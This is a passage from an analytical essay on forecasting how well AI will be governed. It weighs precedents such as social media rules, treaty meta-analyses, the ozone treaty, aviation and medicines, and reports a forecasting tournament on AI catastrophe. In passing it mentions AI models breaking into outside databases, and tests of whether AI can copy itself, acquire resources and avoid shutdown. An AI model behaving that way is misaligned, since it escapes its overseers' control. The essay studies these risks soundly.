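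Experiments can test whether social media causes harm, and their estimates are similar. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 2,700 American adults and paid some of them to leave Facebook for four weeks. Leaving improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger study around the 2020 election, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and a colleague objected that some of those experiments lasted only a day, too short for people to get over missing the service.

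Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which let Luca Braghieri and colleagues compare students who had it with students who did not yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be hard to notice in one teenager, but it could still matter across a country. If 10% of teenagers would otherwise be depressed, and social media shifted every teenager toward depression by that much, the share would rise to about 11.7%. Among the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, that is about 350,000 more depressed teenagers. But a rise of 1.7 percentage points is far too small to explain the 21-point increase in girls' sadness. So legislators could be right to act even if Haidt's critics are right that social media did not cause most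 of that increase.

These experiments tested adults or college students, mostly for a few weeks, so the effect on a girl of 13 who has used Instagram for two years may be larger. Teenagers who quit by themselves may also gain less than those whose whole class quits. Australia's ban could have settled much of this, but so far too few teenagers have stopped using social media to show much about what happens when they do.

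### A score that depends on the year

Judged by adoption, social media governance looks slow but no longer hopeless. Compliance is poor among small foreign sites and Australian teenagers, and unproven among the largest companies, most of whose cases are open or under appeal. Judged by harm, governance has clearly failed on fraud, while the result on mental health is uncertain. The late rules blocked few useful services while the industry grew, but the new ones have drawbacks. In 2025, hackers obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord, many of whom had supplied them to prove their age.

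If a forecaster counts each of the four places as a case and asks only whether its government adopted broad duties, the base rate will depend on the year.

| Date of the count | Broad duties in force | Chance for the next case, by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| June 2023 | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| December 2026 | 3 of 4 | 67% |

Europe's law already existed in June 2023, but its duties for the largest platforms began only that August. Someone who formed a view of social media that summer and never revised it is using half the current figure. The mistake is to count a place that had not yet acted as one that never would. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing a deadline in advance. Within fifteen years of the first alarm, three of the four places had passed a broad law and the United States had not, and no later event can change that count.

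The 67% estimate also has weaknesses. Governments copy one another, so the four places amount to fewer than four independent cases. And if success means passing all four tests, none of the places has clearly succeeded, so the estimate returns to 17%.

### Legislators who promise not to repeat it

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. Two months earlier, Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had written in the *New York Times* that social media, where algorithms choose what users see, was humanity's first contact with AI, and that humanity had lost. In 2024, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders attributed social media's harms to advertising, surveillance, viral spread, lock-in and monopoly, and expected AI companies to reproduce these features.

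If enough legislators mean what they say, the precedent may partly help prevent its own repetition, as Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have helped limit that spread. Some evidence suggests that they do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had negotiated a compromise on the ban but then turned against it, arguing that states must stay free to protect children until Congress passed a law such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

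Rules to protect children from chatbots have also come quickly. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. California passed a law on companion chatbots a year later. The fastest comparable rule for social media, Australia's, took five years. Many of the same officials are involved in both areas. In 2025, 44 attorneys general demanded that AI companies stop sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children, according to the Illinois Attorney General, who helped lead that campaign and the case against Meta.

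However, Congress has not written a general AI law in the three and a half years since Blumenthal's warning, and the obstacles remain. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched a political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Lawmakers who remember one failure may also focus on harms that resemble it. A senator who remembers Instagram will readily support age checks for chatbots, but can learn little from that experience about whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

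Past failures can also lead to rules that are too strict, as happened with genetically modified crops after Europe's beef scandal, and the history of banking suggests that people forget such failures in good years. Legislators will probably pass rules to protect children from AI sooner than they did for social media. The social media precedent is a better guide to enforcement than to timing, because AI regulators will also face companies as rich as Meta, small foreign providers that ignore fines, and teenagers who know how to get round an age check.

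## Counts across many treaties and technologies

Splitting the social media precedent into four places still gives a forecaster only four cases. The alternative to a famous precedent is to count outcomes across a large class, such as all the treaties whose effects somebody has measured, or all the technologies that people could have built but didn't. Researchers have tried to compile both lists, but neither provides a base rate that a forecaster can use without adjustment, largely because of how the researchers found the cases.

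### The measured effects of 53 treaties

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues spent ten years looking for evidence of what these treaties achieved, and published the results in 2022. They searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects (Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). Only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically, and the team analysed 53 treaties (Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*).

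Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance had their intended effects on average, but they found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them. Surprisingly, one of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

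Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they included enforcement, meaning a court or committee could impose a penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds.

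Researchers found the largest effects when they measured at signing, much smaller effects after ratification, and none after treaties came into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have already begun to change.

An AI treaty that nearly 200 countries negotiated at the UN, with yearly reports but no penalties, would have almost every feature associated with poor results. That is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't give a forecaster a probability.

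### Why an average effect is not a success rate

Suppose ten treaties aim to reduce pollution. If five of them cut it by 20% and five raise it by 20%, the average effect is zero and the success rate is 50%. The average is also zero if all ten do nothing, but then the success rate is 0%. When researchers report no significant effect, they mean only that they could not distinguish the average from zero, which often happens when there are few studies or their results vary widely.

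Hoffman and colleagues also had to compare studies of trade with studies of war and child labour. They converted every result to a Z-statistic,

*Z* = estimated effect / standard error,

where the standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty cuts child labour by two percentage points and the standard error is one point, *Z* is 2. A study with four times as much data might find the same effect with half the standard error, and *Z* would be 4. A high *Z* can therefore come from plentiful data as well as from a powerful treaty. Economists have trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries every year, whereas wars are rare, so part of the exception for trade and finance may come from better data.

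The exception is probably not just an artefact, though. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, and finds that the two institutions increased trade on average. But the estimates vary widely, and some are negative.

As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, any such average may partly reflect which countries chose to join. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions mostly attracted countries that would have followed it anyway. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract such countries and constrain them. Raustiala notes in *Information and International Agreements* (2010) that cautious governments often negotiate treaties that more or less preserve the status quo.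 Countries would comply perfectly with such a treaty, but it would have no effect on what they do.

Written penalties are also an imperfect measure of enforcement. Koremenos (2011) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no formal punishments, although its members understand that punishment is possible. If treaties like this one work, they make the group without written penalties look better, so the true benefit of enforcement may be larger than measured. But governments may agree to penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is.

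Poirier and Hoffman accept that the evidence needs to be better and broader, and that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. They registered their methods in advance in a published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. It included comparisons by policy area, enforcement and study design, which left them less room to pick comparisons that suited a conclusion. Even so, they conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That seems too strong, because a failure to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none. A forecaster can reasonably raise the odds that an AI treaty will work if it includes penalties, but the study doesn't show by how much.

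### Technologies that people did not build

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible counterexamples to the common assumption that somebody will always build a useful technology, however dangerous it is. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never started, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, keeps a shorter list of "resisted technological temptations", which are technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but did not.

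A forecaster should count an entry as restraint only if someone who could have built the technology expected to gain from it but held back because of its dangers or a rule against it. Many entries do not meet these conditions.

| Technology | Why people stopped or held back | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, US | Heavy shielding and high costs; missiles could do the job | Mostly not |
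| Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | No target needed a bomb that large | Probably not |
| Copper needles in orbit for radio signals, US | Communications satellites worked better | Mostly not |
| OGAS, a Soviet computer network | Ministries fought over money and control | No |
| Firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns | Official limits, but also a long peace; many villages kept guns | Partly |
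| National nuclear weapons programmes | Foreign pressure, cost or loss of interest | In some countries |
| Trials that infect vaccinated volunteers | Ethical objections and regulators' caution | Yes |
| Spraying particles to reflect sunlight | Opposition from activists and scientists | Yes, but weakening |

Weather control is a harder case. Maas credits treaties with ending American weather programmes of the Vietnam era, but publicity probably did more. The United States seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail from 1967 to turn enemy supply routes to mud. Nobody was sure that the seeding had worked, and it stopped in July 1972, after journalists had exposed the programme. The treaty against hostile weather modification opened for signature only in 1977, though it may still have discouraged later attempts.

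Vaccine trials are a better example. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to learn within weeks whether the vaccine works. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for such trials in 2020, but no regulator used one to approve a Covid-19 vaccine. This was real restraint, but it may have been a mistake, because the ordinary trials took more than three months to produce results while thousands of people were dying every day. Defenders of the decision can reply that preparing a safe dose of the virus would have used up much of the time saved.

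Restraint can also weaken after a technology has been listed as restrained. In 2021, opposition from the Sami people and environmental groups stopped a Harvard team from testing sunlight-reflection equipment in Sweden, and the team gave up the project in 2024. In 2025, a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments in cooling the climate, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles.

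Suppose a quarter of Maas's cases, or 40, pass the test. The base rate of restraint is 50% if people went ahead with 40 other technologies that were equally tempting and dangerous, but 9% if they went ahead with 400. Nobody has compiled a list of these other technologies, so even a perfect list of abandoned technologies could not provide a base rate.

Maas argues that there have probably been more cases of restraint than the record suggests. People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control better than machines that were never built, and analysts may wrongly assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is a good argument against claiming that restraint never happens. Kennedy's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons is an example of the excessive pessimism Maas describes. But Maas also notes that AI lacks some features that helped restraint in the past, such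 as a single owner and a long wait before any profit.

### The ozone treaty

The usual example of a treaty that worked is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most importantly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could thin the layer and expose people to more ultraviolet light, thirteen years before governments adopted the treaty. It originally required only a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, but governments agreed to a complete ban in amendments of 1990 and 1992. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that countries have phased out over 99% of the controlled substances.

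*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tests the sceptics' claim that the treaty was easy because companies already had substitutes. It tracks 14 possible substitutes through patents and scientific articles and compares them with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A more cautious method gave increases of 135% and 180%. Patents climbed gradually after the signing, whereas they should have jumped once if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Molecules that consumers never encountered showed a similar rise, so public pressure is unlikely to explain it.

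Dugoua concludes that the Montreal Protocol's first, modest limits made companies invest in research, which lowered the expected cost of stricter limits and helped governments agree on them. The protocol therefore achieved more than the sceptics allow. But several of its conditions were unusual, so forecasters should hesitate to treat it as a typical treaty.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. The United States also had a strong reason to act alone. A government analysis estimated its benefits from the treaty, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about 170 times its costs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. A fund also helped poorer countries adopt substitutes. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) argues that this fund mattered most, though it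 gets the least attention. China and India, both sceptical at first, joined in 1991 and 1992, after other members had agreed to create the fund.

Scientists can also detect cheating from air samples. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Unlike inspecting a nuclear plant, this monitoring doesn't require the government's permission, because CFCs drift to measuring stations in other countries.

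Applying the harm test to the ozone treaty takes decades. UN Geneva (2024) expects the ozone layer to recover fully in 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, attributes the greater loss to the weather and thinks the long-term recovery is on track. The size of the hole in either year mostly reflects the weather, so neither year alone is a good test of the treaty.

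### Aviation and medicines

Lists of precedents for AI often leave out two of the more successful examples of safety regulation. One is aviation. The US Congress passed the first federal aviation law in 1926, partly because the industry wanted rules that would reassure customers. Between 1968 and 1977, an airline passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about one in 350,000 worldwide. By 2018–22 it was one in 13.7 million, according to the statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague. Better engines and radar explain some of this improvement, but governments also had independent investigators study crashes, and pilots in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially since 1976. Flying became much cheaper over the same period, so the rules can't have been ruinously expensive.

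Aviation regulators can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator had let Boeing's staff do much of the safety certification. Even so, crashes are public and airlines lose customers after them, so the companies have a reason to support strict rules.

American medicine laws mostly followed disasters. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe, Congress passed a law in 1962 that also required evidence that drugs worked. Critics of the 1962 law argue that it reduced the supply of new drugs, and the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that their number fell by more than half afterwards. Defenders reply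 that many of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that the fall had begun before the law.

Suppose a forecaster judges two of the five usual precedents to be successes. Laplace's rule then gives AI a 43% chance of being governed well. Adding three forgotten successes (ozone, aviation and medicines) raises it to 60%, but a fair count also includes forgotten failures. Tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS all did great damage before governments restricted them, and adding those four brings the chance back to 43%.

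### How cases get onto a list

Famous cases come to mind more easily, but they aren't always failures. Many people remember the control of nuclear weapons and the Asilomar conference as successes, for example. Dull cases such as boiler inspection are overlooked whatever their outcome, because few people write books about them.

Researchers have a similar problem with treaties, because they can only measure effects where somebody has collected data. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* describes a database of 2,280 environmental treaties, some between only two countries. That is about 43 times the number of treaties, of all kinds, that Hoffman and colleagues could analyse. If governments collect better data on the treaties they care about, the treaties researchers can measure may work better than the rest.

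Institutions that survive also attract more attention than those that don't. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. A forecaster who uses today's agencies as models will therefore overestimate how long a new AI agency is likely to last.

Rules that follow disasters tend to look late, because the disaster came first, and effective, because a rare disaster usually doesn't happen again soon, whatever the government does. Suppose a certain kind of accident has a 5% chance of happening each year, and legislators respond to one with a useless law. There is a 60% chance that the next ten years will pass without another, so most such laws would seem to have worked.

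Dangers prevented early are the hardest to count. Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. We know she prevented a disaster only because other countries had approved the drug. If every country had refused it, critics of strict rules might cite thalidomide as a sedative needlessly kept off the market.

A forecaster can reduce some of these biases by choosing the rule for including cases before looking at their outcomes. She could take every technology whose dangers a congressional committee examined between 1950 and 2000, and apply the four tests to each as it stood fifteen years after its first hearing. The list would include dull cases, false alarms and cases where rules were abandoned. But it would leave out any danger that engineers or officials dealt with before Congress noticed, so it would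 probably understate how often people manage new technologies well.

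## Which precedents AI resembles, and who says so

After listing past technologies, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one. Most people do this by asking which of them AI resembles, but they disagree about how to answer. Some look for shared causes, some combine several classes, and some think no class fits well enough to yield a number. Others suspect that people choose a class because they like its forecast.

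### Seven features that might explain the outcomes

The five precedents differ widely on seven features that could explain why some rules came early or why companies obeyed them.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | Finance | Internet | Social media | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Uranium, plutonium | Few | None | None | None | Advanced chips, for training |
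| Developers | Ten states; dozens of utilities | Thousands of laboratories | Thousands of banks | Millions of websites | About ten large platforms | About ten leaders, many followers |
| Private profit | None from bombs, some from reactors | Little in 1975, much later | Very large | Small at first, then very large | Very large | Very large revenue |
| Visible disaster before the main rules | Hiroshima | None for gene splicing | Crashes of 1929 and 2008 | None | Myanmar; data scandals | None on the scale of Hiroshima |
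| Agreement about harm | High for bombs | High for germ weapons, low for crops | High after a crash | Low | Disputed for teenagers | Disputed for the worst risks |
| Checking compliance | Good for declared material | Hard | Fairly easy | Hard | Hard without company data | Hard |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Years | Months to years | Months to years | Months |

AI most resembles nuclear technology in its dependence on a scarce input. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The resemblance weakens once a model has been trained, because several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology but notes that AI has much lower barriers to entry. Oversight would therefore have to work at "software speed",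 and treaties may be too slow for that.

AI has few leading developers. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, and even with their Chinese rivals included, the total is closer to the number of large social media platforms than to the number of banks. These companies have far more to lose from a pause than the biologists of 1975 did. According to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026.

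Nothing has yet happened with AI that voters would compare to Hiroshima or the crash of 1929. Known incidents, such as models breaking into outside databases, have harmed few people. Most people agree that chatbots should not harm children, which may be why laws on child safety came quickly, but they agree much less about whether AI could kill millions.

Compliance is hard to check because chips that securely count their own operations are years away and there is no settled method for testing whether a model is dangerous. AI also changes faster than any of the five precedents did. Developers replace their best models every few months, while Europe's standards bodies are more than a year behind schedule.

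AI matches social media on about six of the seven features and nuclear technology on two. But this count weights every feature equally, so someone who thinks a scarce input matters more than everything else would still choose nuclear technology as the precedent.

The histories help a little in deciding how much weight each feature deserves. Social media had few developers and its rules still came late, so having few developers isn't enough to bring early rules. A visible disaster isn't necessary either, since the gene-splicing guidelines came without one. There is better evidence that rules are followed when compliance is easy to check. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, supervisors can calculate capital ratios and air samples reveal banned CFCs, but nobody could check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. AI is hard to check, which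 is a reason to expect trouble getting rules followed, though not trouble getting them adopted.

Five precedents are too few to test seven features, however. Suppose each precedent is either a success or a failure, and each feature is present or absent at random. Any one feature then has a 1/16 chance of lining up perfectly with the outcomes, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the seven does so is

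1 − (15/16)⁷ ≈ 36%.

A forecaster who searches the table for the feature that explains the record may well find one even if none of them matters.

### Vermeer's three futures

Vermeer's RAND study compares four technologies but avoids naming a single best match for AI. The criteria are whether each technology posed serious risks, had both civil and military uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical assets that somebody could control. Nuclear technology meets all four. Encryption was risky and had military uses, but it was easy to develop and left governments with little to control.

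Vermeer then matches the precedents to different ways AI might develop. If AI is dangerous and depends on costly hardware, the precedent is nuclear technology, and an agency like the IAEA would have to assure other countries that they would share in AI's benefits without building their own AI industries. If AI poses little danger, the precedent is the internet, though governments might still fund research and protect privacy.

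The third future, in which AI is dangerous but almost anyone can develop it, is the most awkward. Vermeer prefers genetic engineering to encryption as a model for it, and wants trusted bodies such as the National Academies to help researchers agree on rules.

With this scheme, a forecaster no longer has to decide what AI is like and can estimate what it will become:

P(governed well) = sum over futures of P(future) × P(governed well in that future).

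Someone who gives the three futures chances of 50%, 10% and 40%, and thinks governance would succeed in them 60%, 80% and 30% of the time, gets an overall chance of success of 50%. Two people who disagree about the overall chance can then see whether they disagree about the technology or about governments. AI may also move from one future to another. In a few years, a university may be able to train a model that today requires a vast data centre, and the nuclear precedent would then no longer fit.

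Vermeer's comparison treats genetic engineering as having no military use, which is doubtful. It relies on policy at the time of Asilomar and deliberately excludes biological weapons, yet the Soviet Union had started Biopreparat two years before that meeting. If biological weapons are counted, genetic engineering is a much less reassuring model for the future in which AI is both dangerous and easy to develop. Vermeer also chose the four technologies partly because influential people were already citing them, and left out finance and social media, where the pursuit of private profit did most to delay or weaken the rules.

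Vermeer is pessimistic about pauses. A 2023 open letter called for one, but even many of the letter's signatories ignored it, which suggests that a moratorium fails without agreement about the danger. Some AI leaders have since asked for a slowdown, so agreement may be growing among the people who would have to stop.

### Matching by cause

People who choose precedents by matching features argue that a shared feature is useful only if it helped cause the earlier outcome. For example, it may matter that AI and the internet both spread before anybody could see the damage. Makrehchi applies this idea to separate aspects of AI, comparing its worst risks with those of nuclear weapons, its effect on jobs with that of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread with that of personal computers and mobile phones.

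Makrehchi also proposes tests that could show whether the old precedents still apply. Familiar tools are working if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, but not if harm grows faster than oversight. AI resembles earlier technologies if courts, schools and labour markets adapt to it within years, but it may not if it overwhelms them within months. A forecaster can check these signs every year and shift weight between precedents accordingly, which is better than choosing one precedent and defending it.

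The best reply is that nobody can verify the causes with so few cases, so people can give a causal reason for any match they like. They can also set the standard for success very low. Makrehchi argues that societies have always absorbed disruptive changes into new institutions, and his examples include the exchange of crops, animals and diseases after Columbus reached the Americas. Those diseases killed most of the people living there, so a technology could be "absorbed" in this sense and still fail the harm test badly.

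### Several classes at once

David Manheim, a superforecaster, argues in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that there is no single outside view. Somebody estimating how long Kim Jong Un will live could start from the life expectancy of North Korean men (68), or from the ages at which his brother, father and grandfather died (46, 70 and 82). Dictators of small countries would be a better class. The best might be dictators of small nuclear powers who had watched Gaddafi die after giving up his nuclear programme, but that class has only one member.

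Manheim argued that every reference class comes from a model of how the world works. Demographers, for example, think of age and sex, while political scientists think of coups. Manheim expected a dozen AI researchers to suggest at least a dozen classes for AI, and advised forecasters to consult many classes.

Averaging the forecasts from different reference classes should help, because the squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Suppose one class gives 20%, another gives 70%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.09, which average 0.365, while a forecast of 45% has a squared error of about 0.30. If the event doesn't happen, the corresponding figures are 0.265 and about 0.20. A forecaster who averages gives up the chance of picking the better class, but does better on average than one who picks a class by tossing a coin.

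Readers of Manheim's post objected that the advice leaves out the hard part, which is how to weight the classes. One offered $100 to anyone who could solve that problem. Another pointed out that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary. Even five precedents can form 31 classes, and each added precedent roughly doubles the number.

Manheim agreed that weights were not the real answer and that forecasters should first find a useful causal model. On questions about share prices, for example, other superforecasters built models from past prices, while Manheim used the forecast implied by option prices and easily beat the others. No market provides a comparably accurate forecast of the control of AI in 2040, so forecasters of AI governance have to use rough weights and hope that the errors partly cancel out.

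### No class good enough for a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some events have no usable reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they rank forecasts by how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind past events. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which data it uses, and geopolitical forecasts depend on that choice even more.

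Human extinction caused by AI is further from experience than any of these. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of those shows whether anybody will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. With asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can extrapolate to large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed.

A forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. A 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom, for instance to publish AI models, on the basis of such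 forecasts.

This argument is persuasive about extinction but much weaker about governance, because legislatures vote on bills every year and the probabilities in dispute are rarely tiny. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% on each of a series of regulatory questions, another gives 30%, and the true chance is 60% each time. After about thirty independent questions, the first would have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. Nobody has such a record on AI law yet, though a forecaster could build one within a few years.

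Narayanan and Kapoor draw on precedents themselves. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet. They could reply that this is a broad expectation, not a probability, and they do accept that history offers qualitative lessons. But a government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to act as if it were high or low, and calling AI normal makes slow, familiar regulation look adequate.

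### Reference class tennis

Robin Hanson argues for the outside view with an everyday example of overconfidence, quoted in the LessWrong entry *Inside/Outside View*. He was doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw from a box that a relative had already opened. After carefully ruling out every place where certain pieces could go, he was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or came from another puzzle. He told himself that this was unlikely, and in the end one piece was missing and none was extra. By this reasoning, a person with a compelling story about AI should distrust it too.

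Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the outside view works only in a limited domain, and complained in 2010 that people were using the phrase to end discussions. He later expected people to keep picking whichever reference class gave the answer they wanted and to claim the authority of superforecasters for it. He suggested a test to prevent this. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than those members differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should say so.

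AI fails this test against a narrow class, such as American bank failures. It may pass against all five precedents together, because the hydrogen bomb and Instagram have so little in common that AI hardly stands out. AI can therefore pass just because a class is varied, and the base rate of such a class would be of little use.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, proposed giving up the term "outside view". People had begun to use it not only for reference classes but also for extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting strange claims. Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to name the method they were using. That would help with AI governance, because someone who says that, on the outside view, governments will cope with AI may be relying on a count of past treaties or only on a feeling that alarming predictions are usually wrong.

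Hanson's side can fairly reply that a forecaster who can pick any reference class has some freedom to cheat, but one who can tell any story about the future has much more. Forecasters can also limit their freedom to pick by choosing the class before looking at its outcomes. Yudkowsky's own expectations also rest partly on a comparison. Manheim describes them as drawing on the evolution of intelligence, which has reached the human level only once.

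In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) suspects that people turn to history for comfort. Fascism was defeated and the nuclear arms race was managed, so comparing AI with either implies that AI will turn out well too. That may be true of people who cite Asilomar, but it doesn't fit those who cite social media, usually because they think it went badly. Since the choice of precedent can be biased toward either reassurance or alarm, a reader can't correct for the bias by always shifting the forecast in one direction.

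### Twenty-two forecasters and eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed only because they had not heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring them together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a test of this that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

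| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

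The medians hardly moved, and events outside the project explain part of the movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups. The groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive, with both putting the chance by 2100 at about 90%.

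The sceptics and the worried group started from different reference classes. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly and that people had wrongly predicted technological disasters before, as with the millennium bug. The worried group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. After humans reached most continents, many of the large mammals there died out. One worried participant told a sceptic that reference classes were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, and preferred to argue about the details.

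Another participant noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With four independent events, each with a 50% chance, the first method puts the probability of catastrophe at about 6% and the second at about 94%. Forecasts of governance are open to the same effect. Rules that must pass four independent tests, each with a 60% chance, have only a 13% chance of passing them all, so merely listing more requirements makes success look less likely.

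The disagreement most important for governance was about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected governments and companies to add safeguards as AI grew more powerful. One sceptic compared people to an immune system that would react to early damage. Self-driving cars, which cautious regulators had slowed down, also came up as an example. The worried group answered that the world had handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly, that regulation usually follows an incident, and that competition rewards less careful developers.

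Both groups were therefore using precedents of governance, though nobody had given them a common list. Banking history supports the worried group on timing, because financial laws have usually followed crashes. The sceptics could point to the American ban on funding mirror life, which came before anyone had made the organism. They also gave a much higher chance than the worried group did that powerful AI would go undeployed, either because people agreed not to deploy it or because it cost too much. The closest evidence on that point is the counts of technologies that people did not build, which are uncertain and don't settle it.

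Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of the narrowing would come from a "no", which would lower the worried group's median from 25% to about 23%. On a question about AI regulation, all eleven worried participants said that a "yes" would lower their estimates, while five of the eleven sceptics said it would make no difference.

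However, participants may not know what would change their minds. The worried group mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some of them changed their estimates a lot when politicians merely began paying attention. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians doesn't show how divided opinion is in general. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried participants.

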